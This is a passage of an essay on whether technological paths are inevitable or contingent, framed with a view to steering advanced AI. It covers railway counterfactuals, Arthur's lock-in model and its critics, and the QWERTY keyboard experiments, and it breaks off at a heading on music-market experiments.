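# Historical contingency and inevitability in major technologies, and what they imply for steering advanced AI

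## What it means for a technology's path to be inevitable or contingent

Some writers, such as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) in *The future of AI is already written*, hold that humanity will build "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. Others hold that at many points in the history of technology, a different early event or decision would have led to a different outcome. On the first view, governments and companies can do little more than change when advanced AI arrives, while on the second, their early choices may determine what kind of AI people live with for decades.

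An outcome is *contingent* if small, plausible changes in earlier events would have changed it. The standard width of railway track is an example, because the English engineer George Stephenson chose 4 feet 8½ inches after knowing that gauge from coal tramways near Newcastle, and most engineers since have favoured a broader one, according to the economic historian Douglas Puffert. An outcome is *inevitable* if it would have come about under nearly all plausible earlier histories, so inevitability is a matter of degree. The telescope is a fair candidate, since spectacle-makers in many European towns were grinding lenses by 1600 and one of them was likely to line up two eventually. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of people's choices. A determinist about AI expects machines to take over nearly all human work even if most governments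 would prefer otherwise.

*Path dependence* means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events, including minor ones. New railways nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, so a gauge that reached a region first tended to spread through it. *Lock-in* occurs when a technology stays in use because any single adopter would lose more than it gained by switching. If a railway relaid its track to a better gauge, its neighbours' trains could no longer run on it. *Steering* means deliberately changing a technology's timing, design, control or use, whether or not anyone could prevent its arrival. The British Parliament steered railway development in 1846, when it made Stephenson's gauge the general rule for new passenger lines in Great Britain.

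### Contingency as a matter of degree

*Historical contingency* (1997), by the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, places events on a scale from contingent to necessary, whereas ordinary speech treats them as one or the other. An outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. One way to apply this idea is to imagine rerunning history many times from slightly different starting points. The actual outcome was contingent if these histories end very differently, and close to inevitable if they end in much the same way. Ben-Menahem's later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), describes necessity and contingency as degrees of stability. A necessary outcome is like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back after a nudge, while a contingent one is like a ball on top of a dome, which does not.

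On Ben-Menahem's account, a contingent event can be fully caused. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, illustrates this with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, which preceded the First World War. Suppose that everything in 1914 followed strictly from what came before. If the world had been slightly different and the archduke had survived, events might have diverged further and further from the real ones and avoided the war, or the war might have happened anyway through other events. The war was contingent in the first case and inevitable in the second, but fully caused in both. A historian can therefore explain completely why one technology won and still call its victory contingent. Other scholars, quoted in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, use the word to mean chance, unpredictability or free will. Ben-Menahem's account requires none of these, and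 it allows human action to make a difference without first settling whether the will is free.

To place a technology's path on Ben-Menahem's scale, we need to specify a starting date and a level of detail. Bouterse argues that if science is contingent, its content in 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because a century of events had closed off alternatives. Similarly, the choice of track gauge was open in 1820 and nearly settled by 1900. The level of detail matters because many changes to history would still have produced a national railway network, but not one with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Bouterse traces much of the disagreement about contingency to what people will accept as historically possible and as significantly different. Placements on the scale still depend on those judgements. The scale also has no unit, and nobody can rerun history, so any placement is an estimate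 from indirect evidence.

### Five separate questions

Whether a technology's path is inevitable depends on the level of detail, so it is useful to ask five separate questions: whether a capability arrives at all, when it arrives, which design it takes, who controls it, and what it is used for. For railways, the answer differs from one question to the next.

It is hard to name a small change that would have prevented the steam railway. Collieries already had rails, and by 1814 Richard Trevithick, Matthew Murray, William Hedley and George Stephenson had all built steam locomotives in Britain, so the loss of any one of them would probably not have mattered much. The date could more easily have changed. Trevithick had run a locomotive in 1804, but it was too heavy for the brittle iron track, and stronger rails might have brought the railway age forward by some years. Stephenson's case suggests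 that the gauge could easily have been different. The technology did little to determine who controlled the railways. The Belgian state built its country's first main lines in the 1830s, while Britain left the work to private companies and nationalised them only in 1948. Use also varies by country, with American railways today mostly hauling freight and Japanese railways mostly carrying passengers.

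Proving that the steam railway was inevitable does not prove that its gauge or ownership was. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a whole technology was optional because its design was arbitrary.

### How to test a claim about what would have happened

Claims that a technology's path was inevitable or contingent rest on *counterfactuals*, claims about what would have happened if some earlier event or choice had been different. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, but some are much better than others. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging them, which *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) examines one by one.

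A counterfactual claim must first specify which cause changes and which effect is in question. The answer also depends on how the imagined change comes about and what else stays fixed. Virmajoki asks what a person would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If the oatmeal was missing because nobody had been shopping, there would have been no bread either, but if it was missing because the children had finished it, there would have been bread.

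Tetlock and Belkin also say that a counterfactual should change as little of known history as possible, which rules out imagining Napoleon with missiles. Virmajoki objects that a far-fetched change can still reveal a cause, and that seems right. But such a change cannot show that an outcome was contingent, because contingency means sensitivity to small and plausible changes.

The causal principles that link an altered event to its supposed result should be consistent with each other and with the alteration, and they should fit well-supported theory and statistics. They should also have implications that someone can check elsewhere, so that evidence could count against them. Suppose a historian says that a broader railway gauge would have lasted if Stephenson had started with one, because railways copy their neighbours. Then regions that began with another gauge should often have kept it,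 even without a technical reason. Puffert reports that broader and narrower gauges do survive as local standards in parts of the world, and that local technology and traffic do not explain them. If every region had ended up with the same gauge whatever its starting point, that would have been evidence against the historian's claim.

Such checks rarely settle a case. Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought can have its own favourite counterfactuals, and Virmajoki adds that a defender can usually blame a failed prediction on some side assumption. Virmajoki advises mapping the histories that several theories allow, instead of looking for the single true alternative.

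### The United States of 1890 without railways

Robert Fogel's study of American railways, the best-known worked counterfactual in the history of technology, shows how much a counterfactual's answer depends on the theory behind it. Lance Davis, an economist who took part in the field's turn to statistics, recalls that before 1960 few economic historians doubted that railways had been indispensable to American growth. Fogel tested this belief in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by estimating what the country would have lost in 1890 if it had had only waterways and wagons. He measured the loss as the *social saving*, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without trains.

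For long hauls, Fogel compared the costs of rail and water transport for four commodities (wheat, corn, beef and pork) shipped from ten collecting markets in the Midwest to nearly 200 areas of the East and South that consumed more than they produced. He sampled 30 of the 825 possible routes and included in the water costs lost cargoes, extra wagon haulage, slow boats and canals that froze in winter. He estimated that rail saved 0.6% of gross national product (GNP). For short hauls from farm to market, one of his methods was to value the farmland that would have been too far from water to be worth working without railroads. With indirect costs included, that gave a saving of 2.1%. Later economists cite the total of 2.7%, but Fogel thought that new canals and better roads would have roughly halved the short-haul part. In Davis's summary, Americans without railroads would have reached their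 January 1, 1890 income per head by March 31 of that year. Davis also notes that Fogel proposed a formal optimisation to find the cheapest routes but never solved it, and worked from what he assumed the solution would be.

The philosopher Jon Elster attacked the logic of Fogel's argument. Fogel had supported his case by suggesting that, without railways, Americans would have invented the motor car sooner. Elster replied that a theory of invention strong enough to predict cars fifty years early should also predict railways. Virmajoki defends Fogel by arguing that one can remove only the railways and leave every theory unchanged, just as one can ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at a lower speed. This defence works for the question of how much railways contributed, but it doesn't show that a history without them was ever likely, and Fogel's figure should not be read that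 way.

Half a century later Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, re-estimated the loss with a computed map of the whole transport network. The rates they used came from Fogel. A ton cost 0.63 cents a mile by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon, as Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, lists them, so the real handicap was distance from water. Donaldson and Hornbeck found the cheapest route between every pair of counties and gave each county *c* a score for its "market access", approximately

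$MA_c = \sum_{d \neq c} \tau_{cd}^{-\theta} L_d$

Here $L_d$ is the population of another county *d*, $\tau_{cd}$ is the cost of trade between the two counties, and $\theta$ sets how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. A county has high market access if it can trade cheaply with many people, and a new railway line hundreds of miles away can increase that access. The economists measured how farmland values rose with market access as the network grew from 1870 to 1890, then used that relationship to estimate the effect of removing the railways. Without them, American farmland would have lost 60% of its value, equivalent to 3.2% of GNP a year.

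The total is close to Fogel's, but Donaldson and Hornbeck contradicted one of his conclusions. They found that extra canals and better country roads could have made up for only a little of the loss.

A much bigger change came from dropping both studies' assumption that an extra dollar's worth of labour and materials produces a dollar's worth of goods. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) analysed factory censuses in which manufacturers in the average county spent only about 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of revenue. The paper takes this gap as a sign that market power, scarce credit and similar obstacles kept production too low. If so, closing a business for lack of cheap transport would have destroyed more value than it saved in costs, and the loss would not have shown up in freight bills or land prices. Fogel believed his method gave an upper limit because in reality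 people would have shipped less and saved some of the expense, but shipping less makes the loss larger when production is already too low.

| Estimate for 1890 | What stays fixed without railways | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | The goods shipped, and where they go | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Workers' living standards; population may fall | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, first case | Total population | 5.5%, plus Fogel's 2.7% |
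| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, second case | Workers' living standards; population may fall | 26.7% |

The last figure is for a country with 66% fewer people, mostly because they never immigrated or were never born there, and where the remaining workers live as well as before. If the population is held constant, output falls far less, but workers' welfare drops by about a third. The estimate also assumes that farms faced the same obstacles as factories. If they did not, the loss is 16.5%.

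Removing the railway entirely is a very large change to history. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimated the effects of smaller changes, which are more informative about contingency. Productivity in 1890 would have been 2.6% lower if the network had stopped growing in 1880, and 15.6% lower if it had stopped in 1860. Doubling freight rates would have lowered it by 8.7%. Fogel's estimate implied that American prosperity would have been stable even without the railway, and the general lesson in the 1993 Nobel Prize announcement was that many specific technical changes mattered more than a few great innovations. The newer estimates imply instead that prosperity depended heavily on when and how far the railways spread.

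### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The railway studies measure the effects of a technology. Judging how easily the technology itself could have been different requires other evidence.

Economic models can show under what conditions minor early events decide between rival designs, but not whether those conditions held in a particular industry. Experiments come closest to rerunning history, because researchers can start the same process many times and count how often it ends in the same place, but the results may not apply to an industry outside the laboratory. Counts of *multiple invention*, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same invention, provide evidence about whether and when a capability arrives, but very little about how it is controlled and used.

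Case histories of electricity supply, nuclear reactors, aviation and computer networks can show who chose a design, what the alternatives were and how hard the choice became to reverse, but historians tend to pick the dramatic cases. Statistical estimates are less exposed to that bias when they use a *natural experiment*, a historical event that separates comparable groups almost as an experimenter would. They can measure the effect of a war, a law or a death. The most direct test of determinism is *restraint*, a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that someone had reason to want. It is hard to tell a lasting refusal from a delay, however, and the same difficulty arises in AI's own history, which is short and unfinished.

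## Economic models of lock-in

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall considered several firms whose costs all fall as they grow. One of them would end up with the whole market, but theory could not determine which, because that depended on who got a good start. Nearly a century later W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford University, approached the problem by modelling the order in which customers arrive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gave the first full version of the model. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four journals turned the paper down over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

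### A market with two technologies

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them when their old machine wears out, and then keep what they chose. They know what each technology offers at that moment but ignore what later adopters will do. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or promote it. Both have *increasing returns*, meaning each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

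Suppose two types of adopter are equally common. R-types naturally prefer technology A and S-types naturally prefer technology B, but everyone also gains one unit of benefit for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | $10 + n_A$ | $8 + n_B$ |
| S-type | $8 + n_A$ | $10 + n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The two types arrive in random order, and anyone who finds the technologies equally good takes their favourite.

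At first everyone follows their own preference. Each R-type who arrives adds one to A's lead, $n_A - n_B$, and each S-type takes one away, so the lead moves up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. An S-type chooses A only when $8 + n_A$ exceeds $10 + n_B$, which happens once A is 3 ahead. From then on both types choose A, and every new adopter widens the gap. By the same reasoning, everyone chooses B once B is 3 ahead.

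Suppose three R-types and three S-types choose between A and B one at a time. If the R-types come first, all three choose A. The first S-type would then get 11 from A and only 10 from B, so they choose A, as do the other two. If the S-types come first, all six people choose B.

| A's lead | Chance that A takes the market | Further adopters until lock-in, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 9 |
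| 1 | 2 in 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 in 6 | 5 |
| 3 | Certain | 0 |

Lock-in takes nine adopters on average, but one time in four it happens with the third, the earliest point possible. The first adopter raises their chosen technology's chance of winning from one half to two thirds, while the thousandth almost certainly has no influence.

An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take over the market, but not which one. Arthur's "small events" are whatever the observer does not know, such as the date a particular machine wears out, and they can have ordinary causes.

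Preferences still affect the odds. If R-types got 12 from A at the start instead of 10, B would need a lead of 5 to win them over, while A would still need a lead of only 3 to win over the S-types. A would then take the market five times in eight. The outcome would be less contingent, but B would still win three times in eight.

### The cost of reversal

Suppose A leads by 30. An S-type now gets 28 more from A than from B, so a government that wanted to revive B would have to pay the next adopter at least 28 if it was an S-type, and more than 32 if it was an R-type. A subsidy of 10 would not change either type's choice. To bring A's lead back to 2, where B again has some chance, the government would have to pay 28 adopters in a row, at a total cost of about 460 on average. When A's lead first reached 3, a single payment of 1 to an S-type, or a little over 5 to an R-type, would have been enough.

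Arthur concluded that governments would find it hard to keep two competing technologies in balance, because a small subsidy to the weaker one fails and a large subsidy drives out the leader. Cave's *Prisoners of our own Device* (2009) reports a similar pattern in simulations, where new technologies either failed or displaced the old one but were unlikely to settle into sharing the market with it. Arthur advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the market towards it at the outset. But a technology's eventual benefits may be hard to judge that early, and exploring many unknown alternatives is expensive.

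### When the order of arrival washes out

With *constant returns*, earlier adopters don't affect the payoffs. R-types always take A, S-types always take B, and A's share settles near one half, like the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. After 10,000 adopters, one technology will typically be about 100 adopters ahead, a share of about 50.5%.

With *diminishing returns*, each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. If every plus sign in the payoff table becomes a minus sign, R-types stop choosing A once it leads by 3. The lead therefore never exceeds 3, and the shares again approach one half whatever the order of arrival. In Ben-Menahem's comparison, diminishing returns correspond to the bowl and increasing returns to the dome.

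Increasing returns do not always produce lock-in. In the worked example, if the bonus from earlier adopters stopped growing at 2, no lead could outweigh an adopter's own preference, and the two technologies would share the market indefinitely. Differences between users can also keep a market divided. Two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, coexisted until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well with only a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

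### Network effects, switching costs and David's three conditions

One source of increasing returns is experience. Engineers learn from a technology in use and apply those lessons to later versions, as they did with supersonic aircraft after the first designs had flown. Another source is *network effects*, which make a product more useful to each person as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is of little use to someone whose friends don't have one.

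*Switching costs* are the money and effort existing users would need to change technology, including new equipment, retraining and getting others to change at the same time. They help explain why existing users stay with a technology. Arthur's model, which explains why newcomers keep joining the leader, leaves them out because it assumes that people choose once and never switch. Gateway devices, which let incompatible systems work together, can lower switching costs. Suppliers may prefer to keep them high, since, as Cave points out, a firm can raise its prices to captive customers by as much as it would cost them to leave.

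In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) argued that three conditions had caused lock-in to the standard typewriter keyboard, though economists still dispute the case. *Technical interrelatedness* means that the parts of a system have to fit each other. A railway's track and wheels, for example, wear out at different times, so whichever is replaced must match the other. As Puffert explains, a gauge can therefore outlast every piece of equipment built for it. *Economies of scale* in the whole system mean that a design becomes cheaper to use as more people adopt it. The third condition is investment that is hard to reverse, such as the months a typist spends learning one keyboard layout.

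David added that expectations could magnify a small lead. If buyers want whatever other buyers will choose, a system can win merely because people expect it to.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In the worked example, A and B are equally good overall, so neither outcome is a mistake. Arthur used another example, which Puffert reproduces, to argue that a market can settle on the worse technology. In it, all adopters have the same preferences. A gives the first ten adopters 10 each, and its payoff rises by 1 with every further ten. B gives the first ten only 4 each, but its payoff rises by 3. People who look only at present payoffs all choose A. After 100 adopters they have received 1,450 in total, which is inefficient because B would have given them 1,750. Unlike in the first example, the outcome is not contingent, because the adopters are identical and their order of arrival makes no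 difference.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made the best-known objection to Arthur's argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They accused economists of confusing three degrees of path dependence, and illustrated the distinctions with VHS and Beta, the rival home video formats of the 1970s.

*First-degree* path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. The video market would be an example if the formats were equally good and VHS won by chance. In *second-degree* path dependence, people come to regret the outcome, but nobody could have known better at the time. This would be the case if Beta had later proved superior in ways that early buyers could not foresee. *Third-degree* path dependence is an avoidable mistake, in which the market settles on a worse outcome even though a better one was feasible and people had the information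 to recognise it. For example, most buyers might have preferred Beta from the beginning without realising that others did too.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common but argue that the third should be rare, because someone can usually profit by preventing or ending it. If a company owned B in Arthur's second example, it could sell to early adopters at a loss and recover the money from later ones. Since B creates more value than A over 100 adopters, its owner could afford to outbid an owner of A.

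They also question the assumption that adopters look only at the present. If payoffs depend on how many people eventually adopt, and everyone knows the payoffs, everyone can choose B from the start. If payoffs depend only on how many people adopted earlier, as Arthur intended, it makes sense to wait, and nobody will adopt first without some extra inducement, which an owner could provide.

Even if people know the payoffs, they need a reason to expect each other to choose B. If payoffs depend on the final number of users, someone who expects the other 99 people to choose A gets 19 by joining them and 4 by choosing B alone, so a universal choice of A can also sustain itself. An owner's early discounts and advertising might lead people to expect others to choose B.

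The history of the video formats supports Liebowitz and Margolis on one point, that an early lead need not be decisive. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In the summer of 1977 the American company RCA brought out a VHS machine that could record for four hours. VHS was outselling Beta within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. VHS also won in Europe and Japan, which suggests that longer recording time, rather than luck, decided the outcome, although the evidence is weaker because many of the same companies competed in all three markets. Both formats had owners who recruited partners and matched each other's price cuts, which Arthur's model leaves out.

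### The replies of David and Arthur

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the third degree is rare because of the way Liebowitz and Margolis define it. Their definition requires that people would gain from leaving even after paying all the costs of arranging the move, and rational people would not stay in that position for long. David uses "lock-in" for any state, good or bad, that a system will not leave without an outside shock. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw limits the word to cases where people know of something better and "the costs of switching are not high". By that definition, a technology that is very expensive to abandon is not locked in, although it is the clearest case in David's sense.

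A more substantial point in David's reply is that people could have avoided some switching costs earlier. Suppose that leaving a poor standard would cost 100 and bring benefits of 80. Staying is now efficient, so Liebowitz and Margolis would see no market failure, but the cost of 100 may exist only because an industry committed to the standard too soon. David also complains that they overlook governments, which can sometimes organise a change that private firms cannot, though the change may cost more than it is worth.

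David recommended that governments keep options open for longer than impatient firms would like and use the time to learn where each option leads, rather than pick winners. Waiting also has drawbacks, so the right delay depends on how quickly useful information is likely to arrive.

*In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a hostile blog post, quotes Arthur's reply, which he made in a comment on a later keyboard study. Arthur held that the keyboard had become a rallying point for a larger issue, and that the correct question was whether markets can lock in to inferior outcomes at all. His model shows that they can, but anyone deciding whether to intervene in a market also needs to know how often this happens.

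Puffert observes that the cases cited by proponents of path dependence typically involve imperfect foresight, which would place them in the second degree. That weakens the claim that markets waste obvious opportunities, but the outcomes are just as contingent, because in any of the three degrees a different early event could have changed the result. Even when two designs are equally good for users, the choice between them can determine which company controls an industry.

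### How common lock-in is

The two sides agree that the models don't establish how often lock-in occurs in real economies. Liebowitz and Margolis call the theoretical case "only a demonstration of possibility". David wrote in 1985 that the keyboard story did not establish "how much of the world works this way", and Arthur wrote in 1983 that the model's relevance to the actual economy remained to be proven.

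Applying the model to a real industry means estimating how quickly returns rise, where they level off and how much users' needs differ. It is even harder to estimate what the losing technology would have offered if engineers had kept developing it. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have turned out better than petrol ones, which had pulled ahead between 1896 and 1898 thanks to one or two temporarily superior designs. He cited a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. But this was evidence about a design on paper rather than a car that millions of people had driven and manufacturers had improved for seventy years. Liebowitz and Margolis made a similar objection to claims that electric cars would have been better. Nobody can prove or refute such claims, because nobody knows what engineers would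 have learned about batteries if they had worked on electric cars throughout the twentieth century.

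## Experiments on lock-in: keyboards, laboratory markets and repeated trials

The QWERTY keyboard layout, named after its first six letters, is one of the few supposed cases of lock-in that researchers can test directly. People can still learn to type on a rival layout, whereas nobody can test the steam car that seventy more years of development might have produced. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, and his backer James Densmore arrived at most of the QWERTY layout in 1872, and the arms maker E. Remington and Sons soon began manufacturing their typewriter. In 1936 August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a layout designed for typing with all ten fingers. When David wrote in 1985 that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system", he relied partly on a wartime trial in which the US Navy retrained typists on Dvorak's keyboard.

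### The typing trials

According to David, the Navy had shown that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of a typist's return to full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) after tracking down the Navy's 1944 report, which none of the big libraries they tried could find. They describe it in *Typing Errors* (1996), a shorter article in *Reason*.

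In the trial, 14 typists practised on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, took extra training on QWERTY machines and gained 28%.

The comparison was unfair in several ways. Nobody recorded how the Navy chose either group. The Dvorak group typed well below the Navy's standard of competence despite above-average dexterity, so they would probably have improved a great deal on any keyboard. Their gain was measured from the first test to the last, while the QWERTY group's was measured from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four, which hid some of their progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone hid almost half of it. Correcting for that would raise the QWERTY group's gain from 8 words a minute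 to roughly 15, still short of the Dvorak group's 24. The figures therefore still show some advantage for the Dvorak keyboard, but Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned its patent, ran the trial.

The Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters after the report, but the Treasury blocked the order. In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, commissioned a new test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten government typists trained on Dvorak keyboards for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to recover their old QWERTY speeds. Ten QWERTY typists of matching skill then began a parallel course and improved faster than the Dvorak group. Strong also found the Dvorak typists less accurate (Galbraith and Kay, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2025). He advised against a change, and the government kept QWERTY.

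Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias in turn. *Dvorak keyboard*, an internet forum thread, includes a 1949 letter in which Strong already opposed new keyboards. The letter is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show a fault in his experiment's design. More importantly, Strong tested whether experienced typists should switch, whereas the industry chose its standard in the 1890s, when most future typists had yet to learn any layout. The relevant comparison for that choice is between beginners.

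Good evidence on beginners is scarce. Dvorak's own studies compared pupils of different ages, at different schools, taking different tests. Anson, Simpson and colleagues controlled for earlier experience with QWERTY and found that typists were faster on Dvorak layouts from the start, and that the advantage grew with practice. However, they tested layouts for people who type with one hand.

For ordinary typing, most estimates of Dvorak's advantage are small. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of retraining on Dvorak. In 1978, a group at Oregon State University reached only 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Huchingson, Lampen and Kappa (1985), in *Keyboard Design and Operation*, a review for the US Army, called Dvorak's layout "a slight improvement over QWERTY". Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2.3%, 5% and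 6.2%, and conclude that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. The economist Neil Kay objected in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) that a 2.3% advantage ought to be enough to win a competitive market unless something prevents it.

Retraining is an obstacle to switching. Someone who types for two hours a day and becomes 2.6% faster saves about three minutes a day, so recovering 104 hours of practice would take about five and a half years. Modern computers let users change layouts for free, and Liebowitz and Margolis take the small number who do so as evidence that Dvorak offers little. But switching still takes hours of practice, and for most people the gain is too small to justify them. QWERTY therefore fits David's broad meaning of lock-in, even if the loss is slight, but it is a poor example of an avoidable mistake. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, judged that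 a later defence of David failed because the dispute with Liebowitz and Margolis was about whether anyone could have corrected the outcome in advance.

### Why QWERTY beat its early rivals

QWERTY's early lead was small. By David's estimate, Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Several rival typewriters printed from a wheel or sleeve and could use any layout. One alternative, the "Ideal" keyboard, put DHIATENSOR in the home row, and those ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. David argues that touch typing tipped the market toward QWERTY in the late 1880s because its pioneers used QWERTY Remingtons. Employers then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the skill that employers would pay for. Changing a machine cost less than retraining a typist, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines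 began to offer QWERTY.

A popular version of this history credits a single contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won on a Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests, which featured several fast typists and were won on different machines. If McGurrin had lost in Cincinnati, other demonstrations would still have promoted the Remington.

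They also infer that rival keyboards competed fairly and "just couldn't surpass QWERTY", which is harder to accept. One of their examples is Thomas Osborne, who typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine with another layout. McGurrin had won a five-minute contest some months earlier with 95.8. The two events may have used very different texts, so the figures don't prove that the Caligraph was faster, but they don't support the idea that QWERTY won on speed either.

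### Kay's test of the original design

Kay looked for QWERTY's advantage in the machine rather than the typist. In Sholes's typewriter, each key swung a metal bar up to the paper. The 44 bars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars tended to jam if a typist struck their keys in quick succession. With only 18 other characters to separate the 26 letters, some letters had to hang side by side. To limit jams, these were best chosen from letters that rarely appear together in English.

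Kay counted how often two consecutive letters in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* belonged to neighbouring type bars. With Sholes's 1873 layout, it happened 146 times, or about once every 1,000 words. With the keys in alphabetical order, it would have happened once every 26 words. He later added Dvorak's layout. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, he repeated the exercise with Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and the bars of an 1896 Remington.

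| Layout | Risky letter pairs in Twain | Risky letter pairs in Dickens |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

Such a low count is unlikely to be luck. It undermines the common story that Sholes took a list of the most frequent letter pairs and separated them. An alphabetical keyboard would already have kept those pairs apart, and Sholes's layout also separates thousands of moderately common ones. Another story, that he wanted to slow typists down, conflicts with his correspondence. In 1877 he calculated that typing 60 words a minute allowed a sixth of a second for each letter, and he worried that even a small delay would halve the speed.

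In 2011 Kay thought that his counts strongly supported David and Arthur, because the layout had solved a serious but temporary problem and then outlived it. By 2013 he had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, arguing in *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins* that the layout succeeded through good design, not by accident. Both conclusions have some truth because they concern different periods. Jamming explains why Sholes abandoned alphabetical order, but not why manufacturers kept his layout after 1900, when new machines hung their type bars differently, or why computers, which have no type bars, still use it.

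Kay compared layouts on only one type of machine, so he did not rerun the competition between typewriters either. For QWERTY to win every time, that machine would also have had to beat the rivals that had no typebars to jam. Even on Sholes's machine, other layouts could have worked. Galbraith and Kay found that exchanging V and J, for example, would still have kept the neighbouring pairs rare. They tried ten such exchanges and report that none let typists alternate hands more often than QWERTY, but they checked only the ten most common pairs and five most common triplets of letters. If history began again in 1870, a layout that avoided jams would be likely to emerge, but QWERTY's exact order would be much less likely.

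The journal *Research Policy* published three replies alongside Kay's article. Arthur considered the general question of lock-in more important than the keyboard. Jean-Philippe Vergne's reply, *QWERTY is dead; long live path dependence*, argued that the theory could survive without its favourite example. Margolis welcomed the counts and suggested testing the French and German keyboards. Kay did so, and argued that each was well adapted to its own language. The German layout, for instance, exchanges Y and Z, which changes the letter that hangs between A and S. But foreign designers moved only a few letters of the American layout, so although their keyboards are evidence of careful adaptation, they are not independent trials.

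Galbraith and Kay then examined about 600 letters and other documents from Densmore's papers. They argue that Sholes and Densmore protected the layout by combining a patent with a trade secret. Sholes's 1878 patent includes a drawing of the QWERTY keyboard but does not claim it. A claim would have revealed the rule about rare letter pairs, while the drawing alone stopped anyone else from patenting the layout. This is plausible, but the main evidence for secrecy is that the letters hardly mention the keyboard's design, which would also be true if the partners thought it a minor detail. The letters show they were still discussing changes to the keyboard in 1877. Densmore had already noticed the effort of switching in November 1872, when he wrote that he had to "unlearn as well as learn" the new arrangement.

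### Laboratory markets

Economists can run a small artificial market many times, unlike the typewriter market, which ran only once. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran such markets in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). Volunteers chose repeatedly between two platforms, and their earnings depended on who else had chosen the same one. Everyone would earn more if they all used the better platform, but nobody would gain by moving to it alone. The experimenters also gave the worse platform a head start. Kay notes in *QWERTY and the search for optimality* that the players never got stuck on the worse platform.

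This is evidence against the idea that a head start is enough to lock people in. But Hossain and Morgan's players had several advantages over the typists of the 1890s. They knew what each platform would pay, so they could see which was better. Their markets had only a few people, and a player who switched too early lost a little money and could switch back in the next round.

Group size can change which choice people settle on. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose a number from 1 to 7 over repeated rounds. Earnings depended on the lowest number anyone chose. If everyone chose 7, each person earned $1.30 a round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. But a person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. In all seven groups,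 the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the fourth round and stayed there. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

In that game, one cautious player could spoil the outcome for everyone, but few technologies need every user to switch. *Technology adoption in markets with network effects* (2012), by Claudia Keser, Irina Suleymanova and Christian Wey, offers a closer comparison. Players chose between two technologies and responded to risk as well as to the best possible payoff, so a technology that would be better for everyone was less attractive if it needed many users before it paid off.

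### Eight music markets with the same songs

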